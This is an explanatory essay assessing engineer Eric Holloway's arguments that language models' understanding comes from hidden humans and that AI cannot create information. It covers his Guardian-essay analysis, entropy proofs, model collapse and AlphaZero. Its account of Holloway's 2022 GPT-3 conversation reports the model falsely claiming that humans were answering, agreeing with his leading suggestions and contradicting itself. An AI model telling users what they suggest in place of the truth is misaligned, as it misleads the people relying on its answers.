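# Eric Holloway on ChatGPT and Large Language Models

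## Who Eric Holloway is and what he argues about language models

Eric Holloway is an engineer who writes about artificial intelligence, particularly language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. He has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Baylor University. According to the author's note to his 2022 essay *Soylent AI is…people!*, he is also a captain in the US Air Force, served in Afghanistan, and co-edited the book *Naturalism and Its Alternatives in Scientific Methodologies*. He is a Senior Fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The Center is part of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that some features of living things point to a designer.

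The Center produces Mind Matters News, which publishes Holloway's essays. The site's outlook is explicit in a donation appeal below its articles, which refers to "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the view that people have abilities no animal or machine shares.

Holloway argues that whatever understanding a language model shows comes from people, whether they wrote the text it was trained on, tidied its output, or were paid by companies to write and rate sample answers. He concludes that no amount of progress in such models leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work.

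He does not dismiss all AI. At the end of 2020 he helped pick the year's ten real advances in AI for a Mind Matters podcast countdown, which ranked protein folding first. In Mind Matters' *AI Language Models* (2025) he predicted that coding assistants would bring many more people into programming by making it easier to start.

### His essays and talks

Holloway's main pieces on language models, with the podcast episodes that belong with them, are:

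- November 2020: in *Did GPT-3 Really Write That Guardian Essay Without Human Help?*, he looks for signs of human editing in an opinion piece that *The Guardian* credited to GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI.
- April 2022: in *Soylent AI is…people!*, he questions GPT-3 and concludes that people are behind its answers. "Soylent AI" is his name for a system that its makers present as automatic but that, in his view, runs on human work.
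- April 2022: in a sequel, *AI Companies Are Massively Faking the Loophole in the Turing Test* (2022), he proposes that judges presume a chatbot to be human until someone proves otherwise.
- June 2023: Holloway (2023), in *Can AI Create its Own Information?*, answers no, on the basis of a theorem about entropy.
- After June 2023: in *Does ChatGPT Pass the Creativity Test?*, he sets out criteria for creativity. The essay carries no date on the site's page of Holloway pieces, but it stands above the June 2023 essay in a list that runs from newest to oldest.
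- 1 May 2025: podcast episode 341, *Can Evolutionary Processes Take Credit for Human Creativity?*, which draws on a chapter Holloway co-wrote for the book *Minding the Brain*.
- 8 May 2025: episode 342, *AI Language Models*, on plagiarism and creativity.
- 15 May 2025: episode 343, *Why Our Minds Are More Than "Meat Computers"*, on whether the mind is a kind of computer.

The episode dates come from Play Podcasts' *Mind Matters* listing, which runs to May 2026 and doesn't name Holloway in any later episode. Robert Marks spoke with Holloway in all three conversations and co-wrote the chapter with him. Marks is a professor of engineering at Baylor and directs the Walter Bradley Center, according to Academic Influence's *Robert J. Marks II*.

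Mind Matters files staff reports under Holloway's name next to his own essays, so he did not necessarily write everything listed there. For example, *Why the Human Mind Is Not and Cannot Be a Meat Computer* (2025) is a staff summary of episode 343, and much of the wording is the staff's. The transcript of episode 342 is a better source for his recent views in his own words.

### How a language model is trained and how it writes

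A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, engineers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. In base 2, the penalty is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5, and 6.6 bits for 0.01. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After many repetitions of these steps, the network predicts text well.

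The model writes by making the same prediction repeatedly. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the network gives "mat" a probability of 60%, "sofa" 30% and "roof" 10%. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in to get the next token. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, compares this to the autoregressive models of economics, which forecast a series from its own past values. Because the pick is random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged, while at 0.5 it squares them and rescales them to add up to 100%, so "mat" rises to about 78% and "roof" falls to about 2%.

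Holloway describes the process in simpler terms. In the Soylent essay he likens GPT-3 to a Markov text generator, which picks each word from a table of what tends to follow the words before it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, produced such text in 1948 by letting each word depend only on the one before it. Holloway's 2020 essay quotes part of the result, "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". By 2025 Holloway was telling listeners that ChatGPT is a huge library of lookup tables and that it predicts one character at a time.

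That last description is wrong in two ways. Current chatbots predict tokens, which are usually longer than a character, and they cannot work by lookup table. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a table with one row for every possible run of just ten tokens would need about 10^47 rows. GPT-3 has only 175 billion weights, so it cannot be storing a row for each context. It has to compute its probabilities from patterns that many texts share, which is also why it can continue a sentence that nobody has written before. Denying that this computation amounts to understanding would require a different argument from the one about tables.

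After this first round of training, a network continues text, so if a user types a question, it may well produce four more questions instead of an answer, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers therefore train it further with the help of labellers, people whom companies pay to write or rate sample answers. First, the labellers write good answers to a range of requests, and the developers train the network to predict those answers token by token. Then the labellers rank several of the network's own answers to the same request. The developers train a second network to predict the rankings and use its scores to adjust the first network's weights, making highly ranked kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way, in January 2022, and Holloway's sequel essay discusses it.

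Labellers influence the model's answers through its weights. They do their work before the model answers a given question and do not need to be present when it does. Developers have since added rounds of training in which a program marks the answers, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests or comparing the result of a calculation with the known one. In those rounds people choose the tasks and write the checker, but nobody has to write out the solution that the model finds.

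### Shannon entropy

Holloway's 2023 essay measures the information in a body of text by its Shannon entropy, a term he uses there without defining it. Entropy is a measure, in bits, of how unpredictable the output of a source is. If a source X produces outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(X) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Each term is an outcome's surprise, −log₂ p, multiplied by its probability, p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, since each side has a probability of one half and therefore a surprise of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprise of only 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, because an observer learns nothing from the toss.

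The same sum gives the entropy of a language model's next token. In the cat example, the entropy is about 1.3 bits at a temperature of 1 and about 0.86 bits at 0.5.

Two features of this definition matter for everything Holloway builds on it. First, entropy is a property of a source, meaning a set of probabilities, so a single finished text has an entropy only relative to some assumed source. Second, entropy does not measure meaning. A machine that types 26 letters and a space at random, with equal probability, has an entropy of log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character. Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English has about 1 bit per letter, because so much of it is predictable from what came before. By this measure, random gibberish has more information per character than ordinary English, so anyone who reads "information" as "ideas" or "knowledge" will misread a theorem about entropy.

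### Conservation of information

Holloway's thesis draws on an older claim. In the Soylent essay he states a principle he calls conservation of understanding, which holds that if an AI system shows understanding, a human somewhere in the system supplies it. He presents this as a corollary of "conservation of information", an idea from William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who is a leading advocate of intelligent design and, like Holloway, a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center. Dembski worked out the mathematics with Marks, largely while arguing about evolution.

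Dembski and Marks treat solving a problem as a search for a target among many possibilities. If a blind search, which picks at random, succeeds with probability p, and a hint or a good rule about where to look raises that probability to q, then the hint or rule provides log₂(q/p) bits of what they call active information. They hold that obtaining the hint or rule always requires information as well.

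A prize is hidden in one of 1,024 boxes, stacked in 128 rows of eight, and a player may open one box. Blind search succeeds with probability 1/1,024. If a friend points out the right row, the player's chance rises to 1/8, which is 128 times better, so the hint is worth log₂ 128 = 7 bits. But the friend had to know the row. If the player had instead chosen a row at random, the chance of getting the right row would have been 1/128, and the chance of then picking the right box 1/8. The combined chance is 1/1,024, the same as blind search.

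The general result follows from a short argument about averages. If the searches in a pool have an average chance of success p, at most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or better, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above p. Someone who picks a search from the pool at random therefore has at most a p/q chance of getting one that good. In bits, the luck needed to find such a search is at least log₂(q/p), which is also the gain from raising the chance of success from p to q.

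The arithmetic is right, but critics object to averaging over all possible searches as if each were equally likely, which is equivalent to averaging over all the ways the world might have been arranged. The real world is much more orderly than that average, and a search can exploit the order.

A surveyor wants to find the highest of 1,024 points along a ridge that climbs steadily to a single summit and then falls away. The surveyor measures two neighbouring points in the middle. The higher one shows which half contains the summit, and each further pair of readings halves what remains. This method always finds the summit within twenty readings. Twenty random readings would find it about 2% of the time, so the method has an advantage of around 5.7 bits, and the surveyor needs no help from anyone who knows where the summit is. The method would lose this advantage if someone shuffled the heights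 at random. Nearly all possible arrangements of the heights are shuffled ones, which is why the average result across all of them is so poor, but the heights along a ridge are ordered.

Defenders of the principle can reply that the smoothness of the ridge is itself information and that its origin needs explaining. That is a fair point, but in making it they concede that the bits can come from the landscape, whereas Holloway's corollary needs them to come from a person. The theorem concerns only the probability of hitting a target, and Holloway's essay does not derive the need for a person from it. His principle is most plausible for a model trained only on human writing, where people are the obvious source of whatever the model has. Once a model also learns from a program that runs its code and reports whether the tests passed, part of what it learns comes from how the code behaved.

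## Holloway's two tests of whether humans were behind GPT-3

### The *Guardian* essay

On 8 September 2020, *The Guardian* ran an opinion piece, credited to GPT-3, arguing that people have nothing to fear from AI. Tobitt (2020) reports in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* that Amana Fontanella-Khan, the paper's US opinion editor, commissioned it and worked with Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley. They asked GPT-3 for 500 words in simple language and gave it an introduction to continue. Porr generated eight essays, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. The resulting piece was a little over 1,100 words long, according to TechTalks (2020).

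The newspaper's editors disclosed this in a note under the article, writing that they had taken the best parts of each essay, cut lines and paragraphs, and changed the order in places. Holloway quotes the note in his 2020 essay for Mind Matters and then tries to find where the outputs were joined. He assumes that GPT-3 only reproduces statistical relationships between words, so one output should have similar statistics throughout, while separate outputs should differ. If so, the statistics should jump wherever an editor joined two outputs.

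To look for jumps, he took two large chunks of the article, known as windows, and counted how often each letter occurred in each. He calculated the cross entropy between the two sets of letter frequencies, then slid the windows along the text and repeated the calculation. If p is the set of frequencies in one window and q the set in the other, the cross entropy is

H(p, q) = −(p₁ log₂ q₁ + p₂ log₂ q₂ + …).

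The cross entropy is the average surprise, in bits, of a reader who expects the frequencies q when the letters actually follow p. For example, with an alphabet of two letters, A and B, one window might be half A and half B, so p = (0.5, 0.5), and the other 90% A, so q = (0.9, 0.1). The cross entropy is then 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 3.32, or about 1.74 bits. For p with itself it is 1 bit, so expecting the wrong mix adds 0.74 bits.

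Holloway's graph of the *Guardian* article has two big jumps. One falls just before a passage on why humans would knowingly put themselves at risk, and the other just before the closing address to the reader. He noted that both jumps coincide with changes in the train of thought and divide the article into a beginning, middle and end. He concluded that the editors had created the narrative and that the only human-like intelligence in the piece came from humans.

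The graph does not support so strong a conclusion. Letter counts vary with the subject as well as the source. In ordinary English, only about 8 letters in every 1,000 are a k, so a passage that uses the word "humankind" ten times will more than double the count. The whole article has only about 5,000 letters, so chance could also affect the counts substantially. Both jumps occur where the topic changes, so Holloway may have detected only a change of topic.

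Cross entropy is also an awkward measure. Holloway describes it as measuring how different two distributions are, but it includes the entropy, or unpredictability, of p. In the two-letter example, p with itself gives 1 bit and q with itself gives 0.47 bits, where a measure of difference alone would give 0 for both. The curve can therefore move just because one passage uses its letters more evenly. Subtracting the entropy of p would have solved this.

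More seriously, Holloway had no unedited GPT-3 essay to compare with, and he set no threshold for what counts as a big jump. His only comparison is a graph of his own article, which drops and climbs where he quotes *The Guardian* and spikes where he quotes Shannon's random text. This is some evidence that letter counts change when a different writer's words begin, but it doesn't show how much they vary within a single GPT-3 essay. He could have got a rough idea of that from GPT-2, the previous model, which OpenAI had released for download a year earlier.

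The method also seems to have missed most of the joins between essays. If the editors used something from each of the eight essays, as they said they did, the article has at least seven joins, but Holloway found only two jumps.

The editors' note is better evidence than the graph. It shows that people selected the material and decided its order, so the article's structure did not come from GPT-3 alone. Porr later confirmed to Laura Smith of *California Magazine* that all the content came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim". The note does not show whether each essay made sense by itself. The editors wrote that they could have run any one of them whole, but readers could not check this because the paper had not published the originals in full, as The Next Web (2020) complained on the day the article appeared. Holloway's conclusion depends on the separate essays having no coherent argument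 of their own, and he had not seen them.

### Soylent AI and Gary Smith's suspicion

Holloway was using the name "Soylent AI" by May 2021, in comments for Mind Matters' *Can Uplift, a “Hive Mind” Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?* (2021). The name comes from the 1973 film *Soylent Green*, in which a food turns out to contain people. Uplift was a chatbot that its promoters wanted to sell to companies as part of a "hive mind". Holloway noticed that people played a significant part in the system. He reasoned that a person who reviews the prompts can steer the program towards the right part of its store of facts and perhaps adjust the response, so he was not surprised that the output was more coherent than a purely automatic system's.

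That is a fair account of how such a system could work, but Uplift's promoters were open about the human part, since they advertised it as collective intelligence. OpenAI presented GPT-3 as a model that generates text by itself, so Holloway needed evidence of people OpenAI had not mentioned to call it Soylent AI.

He got the idea from Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College and another Senior Fellow of the Walter Bradley Center. In January 2022 Smith put odd questions to GPT-3 and received nonsense. When he tried again on 18 March, many of the answers were sensible, but some new questions still produced bad ones. GPT-3 answered that a banana was easier to catch than an angry cat because bananas are smaller. The next day it gave the cat's agility as the reason. Smith had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors as labellers, and in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion*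 (2022) he inferred that they were correcting the answers by hand overnight. He compared GPT-3 to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a chess master hidden inside.

A simpler explanation for the overnight change is that the answers came from two versions of the model, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, both of which OpenAI was offering. Users who put Smith's questions to both found that the older version's answers matched those of 18 March and the newer version's matched those of 19 March. When Katyanna Quach of *The Register* asked OpenAI about Smith's claim, a spokesperson said the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith then wrote that he had been mistaken, although the sudden improvement still puzzled him. His Mind Matters article has no correction.

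### The 2022 conversation

Holloway ran his own experiment in the Playground, a web page where a user types some text and the model continues it. He used text-davinci-002 with the default settings and published the conversation as 230 numbered lines in the Soylent essay for Mind Matters.

Holloway began with riddles about chairs, spheres and cars. GPT-3 did well on most of them, but it also answered that a solar-powered car will not drive if it is out of gas. This made him suspicious, because he expected an AI that understood a question to answer it correctly every time, whereas he thought people were good at understanding but not always as good at logic. He asked whether AI or humans were answering, and the reply was that humans were. He could not imagine a program producing such coherent answers to his follow-up questions, so he decided that the reply was true. He also noticed that some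 responses took longer than others, found nothing about human writers on OpenAI's website, and read the standard warranty disclaimer in its terms of use as legal cover.

A language model would produce all of this without human help. It picks tokens by probability, which doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even to a question it has apparently understood. Its answers are coherent because the Playground gives it the whole conversation so far. Once the text contains a statement that humans are answering, the most likely continuation is one that fits that statement. Holloway's next question, whether "you humans" were well paid, made such a continuation even more likely.

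The transcript contains a good deal of evidence against him. GPT-3 tends to agree with whatever he suggests. At line 54 the answer is that OpenAI does not need to rename its platform "human and machine learning". Holloway then asks whether a more appropriate name would be more transparent, and by line 60 the answer is that OpenAI should adopt it. Some of the details he reports about the staff's work began as his own suggestions. He proposed that the staff choose from a set of ready-made responses and adjust them by hand, and the replies repeat his wording after a "yes".

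Other answers contradict each other. GPT-3 answers at line 177 that it has told no lies, and at line 181 that it has told at least one. After Holloway complains about the word "we", it replies at line 167 that it will switch to the singular immediately, and it repeats this at lines 203 and 205. Yet line 207 begins "We enjoy spending time with our friends and family", where a person could simply have typed "I".

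In several places the model also writes Holloway's part. Lines 152 to 155, all of which he attributes to GPT-3, consist of a question about its bad grammar, an answer, another question and another answer. A program that continues text will naturally write the next question too if the software does not stop it after the answer. Holloway assumed instead that the staff had interjected a question to end a line of conversation. An employee might have done all these things, but they are ordinary behaviour for a language model.

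Holloway tested GPT-3 again for the sequel in Mind Matters. This time it replied that it was a computer and guaranteed that no human was involved. He attributed this to a more "wily" human, if there was one, and again concluded that OpenAI was using people. But the reply "human" can be evidence that staff were answering only if the reply "computer" would be evidence against it. Suppose he thought staff and a program were equally likely to be answering, and that staff would say they were human 60% of the time and a program would say so 30% of the time. The reply "human" should then raise his estimate that staff were answering from 50% to 67%, and the reply "computer" should lower it to 36%.

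Several simple checks would have been more informative:

- Lead the model the other way. In a new session, he could have asked "you programs" about their maintenance and seen whether it agreed just as readily. Asking the original question in a hundred new sessions would have shown how often it claimed to be human.
- Send many requests at once. If a script had submitted 400 different questions at the same moment, a staff of 40 would have had ten each to answer.
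- Time the responses. A person needs about eight minutes to read 2,000 words, so a relevant reply within seconds would have ruled out a human reader. Holloway mentioned delays but gave no timings.
- Display the probabilities. The Playground had an option to show the probability of each token, which a person typing an answer could not easily have faked.

Without checks like these, he was relying on how human the answers sounded, which people judge poorly. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), participants who read conversations and decided whether a speaker was human or AI did worse than chance overall.

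### What OpenAI had published about its labellers

People did help to make text-davinci-002, and OpenAI had announced this kind of work before Holloway's experiment. In January 2022, OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, described the new default models as "trained with humans in the loop". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The training set for written answers had about 13,000 prompts and the one for rankings about 33,000. For each ranking, a labeller put between four and nine outputs in order, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to train on. The developers used a further 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for the last round of training.

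OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 a little differently. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes training on human-written answers and on highly scored samples of the model's own output. According to OpenAI's model index, labellers had rated these samples 7 out of 7.

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that some of the training prompts came from the Playground itself. A labeller might therefore write a good answer to a question that a user had typed there, and that answer would help shape a later version of the model. In *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader looked for traces of this by rewording Smith's questions. GPT-3 firmly rejected adding sour milk or sour cream to grape juice but was noncommittal about sour cream in wine. The reader suspected that some answers came more or less directly from people.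 That is possible, but a few rewordings are not enough to tell, and people would still have written those answers beforehand.

In the sequel, Holloway acknowledged that OpenAI's announcement described people training the model on old data, but he countered with GPT-3 output stating that humans sometimes shaped the model's responses in real time.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to him, and neither of his essays carries a correction. *Found! ChatGPT's Humans in the Loop!* (Holloway, 2023) repeated the claim for ChatGPT, again based on the chatbot's own statements. The only support he found in OpenAI's documentation was advice that customers have a person review outputs before using them. He suggested to ChatGPT that OpenAI must be following this advice internally, and ChatGPT agreed. He also cited reports by Bloomberg and others that he thought were consistent with hidden human work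 elsewhere in the industry, which would at least make the suspicion reasonable.

A Mind Matters article comparing GPT-3 with the site's own writers does not fit Holloway's theory. The site took the GPT-3 text directly from OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs use the model, because ChatGPT was thought to have people behind it. The Playground is a front end to that same API, so the article treats the kind of output that Holloway had attributed to people as machine-written.

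Today anyone can download a language model, disconnect the computer from the internet and have a longer and more coherent conversation than Holloway's. This removes his main reason for suspecting OpenAI, his belief that no program could have given such answers, but it does not prove what the company was doing in April 2022.

### Conservation of understanding

Holloway's conversation with GPT-3 inspired his principle of conservation of understanding, which holds that any understanding an AI shows comes from a human somewhere in the system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of building a generally intelligent system and asking it how to make money for investors. Holloway concluded from his principle that this plan was impossible, and called it the information-theory equivalent of a perpetual motion machine.

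The principle could mean that a person writes or corrects the answers while the system is running, as Holloway believed happened with GPT-3. That would be a real obstacle to Altman's plan, since more customers would require more staff. But nobody can do this for a model running offline. Anyone who accepts, as Holloway did, that GPT-3's answers showed understanding has to say the same of a downloaded model that answers as well or better.

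It could also mean that the understanding originally came from the people who wrote the training text and the labellers' answers, which is much more plausible for GPT-3. Scientific American's *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans* likewise stresses how many people such models depend on. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion compared the model to a young child who gets a question wrong, hears the right answer from a parent and repeats it the next day. The answer came from the parent, but the child is still the one speaking, and almost everything a young child knows came from somebody else. Another commenter objected that repeating a corrected answer is no sign of understanding, and that a fair test would need a new question requiring the same knowledge. Both points seem right, because where an answer came from is a separate question from whether the speaker understands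 it.

Neither version follows from Dembski's conservation of information. Even if a search needs information beforehand, that is no reason to expect a person to be typing the replies during the conversation. The information also doesn't have to come from people, as the ridge example showed. The argument further requires understanding to be the quantity that Dembski's theorem measures, and Holloway does not show that it is.

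Altman's plan would still be possible even if all of GPT-3's understanding came from people. A perpetual motion machine fails because doing work uses up energy that the machine cannot replace, but using information does not use it up. Once the labellers have finished, OpenAI can copy the weights to any number of computers and answer any number of questions without more help from the labellers. Holloway would need a separate argument that a trained model can never produce information that was missing from its training data.

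## Whether a model can produce information that was not in its training data

### The June 2023 proof

Holloway offered a general argument in June 2023, in his essay on whether AI can create its own information. It has five steps:

1. People produce a dataset, D. Its Shannon entropy, H(D), measures the information in it.
2. Training is a function, T, which turns the dataset into a model, T(D).
3. Generating text is another function, G, which turns the model into new data, G(T(D)).
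4. Applying a function F to a random variable X never increases its entropy, so H(F(X)) ≤ H(X).
5. Therefore H(G(T(D))) ≤ H(T(D)) ≤ H(D).

Holloway concludes that AI never creates new information, whatever the dataset or algorithm, and that the singularity will never happen. "Singularity" usually means runaway growth of machine intelligence, but he uses it for the point at which AI takes over from human creativity.

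Step 4 is a theorem. A function can merge several outcomes into one but cannot split one into several. A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A function that maps each roll to odd or even merges the six outcomes into two, which leaves 1 bit.

The theorem applies only if the same input always gives the same output. Language models don't usually work that way, because the software picks each token at random. Training normally involves chance too, since it starts from random weights and shuffles the data.

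Suppose a prize is in one of 32 boxes, arranged in four rows of eight, and the dataset contains only the prize's row. The four rows are equally likely, so the dataset has an entropy of 2 bits. A model trained on it picks a box using the row from the data and a column chosen by three coin tosses, which serve as a random seed with 3 bits of entropy. All 32 answers are equally likely, so the output has an entropy of log₂ 32 = 5 bits, 3 more than the dataset. In general, for a dataset D and an independent seed S, the upper limit on the output's entropy is H(D) + H(S), not H(D).

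Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, in practice, sampling software computes its random-looking numbers from a seed by a fixed rule. The output can therefore gain no more entropy than the seed has. But the seed comes from outside the dataset, so step 5 fails.

### The data processing inequality

Holloway could reply that coin tosses aren't information in the usual sense. The model in the example names the right box one time in eight, which is no better than guessing within the row. A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this reply precise.

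The theorem uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(W; Y) = H(W) − H(W|Y),

where H(W|Y) is the entropy left in W once Y is known. Let W be the state of the world, D a dataset about it, and Y an output that a program computes from D, with or without an independent random seed. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; D).

In the example, the location of the prize has 5 bits of entropy. The dataset reveals the row and leaves 3 bits of uncertainty, so it contains 2 bits about the prize. Someone who hears the model name a box still knows only the row, so the output also contains 2 bits about the prize, even though the output itself has 5 bits of entropy.

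An important part of Holloway's claim holds under this version, which his essay does not use. A model whose training data end in 2022 cannot determine who won a 2024 election by generating more text for itself.

However, the theorem no longer applies once the model receives anything new. If a sensor on the shelves answers three yes-or-no questions about the column, each answer halves the remaining possibilities, and the model can name the right box every time. The extra 3 bits come from the shelves, not from a person. Models today routinely receive search results, measurements and error messages from code they have just run.

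Shannon entropy also cannot measure what people learn from a mathematical discovery. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The number determines its factors, so their entropy is zero for anyone who already knows the number, and by this measure Cole gave his audience no information. Axioms determine their theorems in the same way, so the inequality does not rule out the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026.

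Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. In one experiment they used a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule that updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates from a random start. Under one rule the models quickly learned to predict it perfectly, and there was little to learn. Under another the result looked random and the models learned almost nothing. Under a third they improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. The starting row determines the result in all three cases, so Shannon entropy does not distinguish them. Epiplexity can separate cases that Holloway's measure cannot, but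 Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not show that what a model learns will be useful.

Even where the inequality holds, it limits only the amount of information. A program that adds up a column of figures can print a total that appears nowhere in the column, although the total has no more entropy than the figures. The limit is also very large for a language model. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 trillion bits at about four letters per token and 1 bit per letter. A proof 30,000 letters long has about 30,000 bits, so a model could write around two billion such proofs before reaching the limit.

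The proof does not distinguish machines from people. If a person's brain is a function of genes, upbringing and experience, the same inequality applies to everything that person writes. Holloway believes that minds are not computable, but the entropy argument does not support this, so he needs it as a separate premise.

### AlphaZero

Six years before Holloway's essay, DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network computed a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.

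AlphaZero then played against itself. Before each move, it used the network to explore likely continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first guess. The rules determined the final score: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training program adjusted the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the moves the search had favoured and its predicted scores closer to the actual ones, which improved later searches.

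After four hours of training, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it discovered for itself the 12 openings that people play most often.

AlphaZero does not violate the theorem about entropy, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are best. But this shows how little the theorem rules out. People wrote the rules and the learning algorithm, as Holloway could fairly say, but nobody supplied the strategy, and the program learned to play better than any person. Chess is especially well suited to this kind of learning because its rules determine the result of every finished game.

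### What happens when models train on their own output

Citing experimental evidence in the May 2025 Mind Matters podcast, Holloway said that if all the available AI models generated content, trained on it and repeated the process, they would be "provably always going to go downhill" and end in repetition or gibberish. Researchers call this decline model collapse. Human writers, he argued, keep improving by practising and reading other people's work.

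One cause is sampling. Suppose one document in every 1,000 is about a rare subject. Even if a model has learned this proportion perfectly, a sample of 1,000 documents from it will miss the subject about 37% of the time. A new model trained only on a sample that misses the subject cannot learn it, and neither can its successors.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on real Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity, their measure of performance, is 2 to the power of the average penalty in bits. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

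Next, they had the model continue every 64-token block of the training text with 64 tokens of its own. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original, and repeated the process. They ran each version of the experiment five times. When they kept none of the original text, performance declined, by their account "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they kept a random 10% of it in every generation, the decline was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

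Shumailov and colleagues also proved a result that fits Holloway's word "provably". They showed that if a bell curve is refitted in each generation to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, its width shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. The proof assumes that every generation discards all earlier data.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that this assumption is unrealistic for leading developers. They found eight different definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. They also noticed that in the 2023 version of the OPT-125m study, perplexity first rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, so the later models were worse than the original but did not keep getting worse. They do accept that losing rare material is a real danger.

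### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, and each generation became worse at predicting the original kind of story. In the other version, the new stories were added to the old ones, and the later models did as well as the first or slightly better.

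Accumulating data also gives each new model more to train on, so the researchers ran a third version in which the datasets were just as large but contained only new model output. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the old data matters in itself. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this test shows the value of a fixed starting dataset, not of human writing.

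They explain the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, round i adds an amount proportional to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many rounds there are.

Limiting the error does not make a model improve. In the same study, image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still got slightly worse and gradually lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which the final model under accumulation did worse than one trained only on real data, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persisted even with a mixture of real and artificial data. These studies refute the claim that models always get worse, but they don't show that a model can keep improving on its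 own unchecked output. Holloway's contrast with the human writer requires only the weaker claim that models don't keep improving this way.

### Filtering the output

A model can improve if something separates its good answers from its bad ones. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Beyond Model Collapse* with a network that calculates eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. After training on 200,000 solved examples, the network gave answers within 1% of the correct values 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time, but the network often couldn't pick it out. The candidate it rated most probable was that accurate only 19.2% of the time.

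The researchers then trained new networks on the first one's answers. A network trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, did worse than the first one. When a program kept only the answers within 1% of the correct values, accuracy nearly doubled.

The checker need not be perfect. Suppose it keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. For a simplified classification task with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that training succeeds as long as the share of wrong answers before filtering is below

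p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

If a checker keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, p* is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. Training can then succeed even if nearly three-quarters of the raw answers are wrong.

In a second experiment, on news summaries, training on the best eighth of a model's output gave better results than training on the entire human-written set. This is weaker evidence against Holloway than the eigenvalue experiment, because the checker selected the best summaries by comparing them with the human ones, while the eigenvalue checker needed only a calculation.

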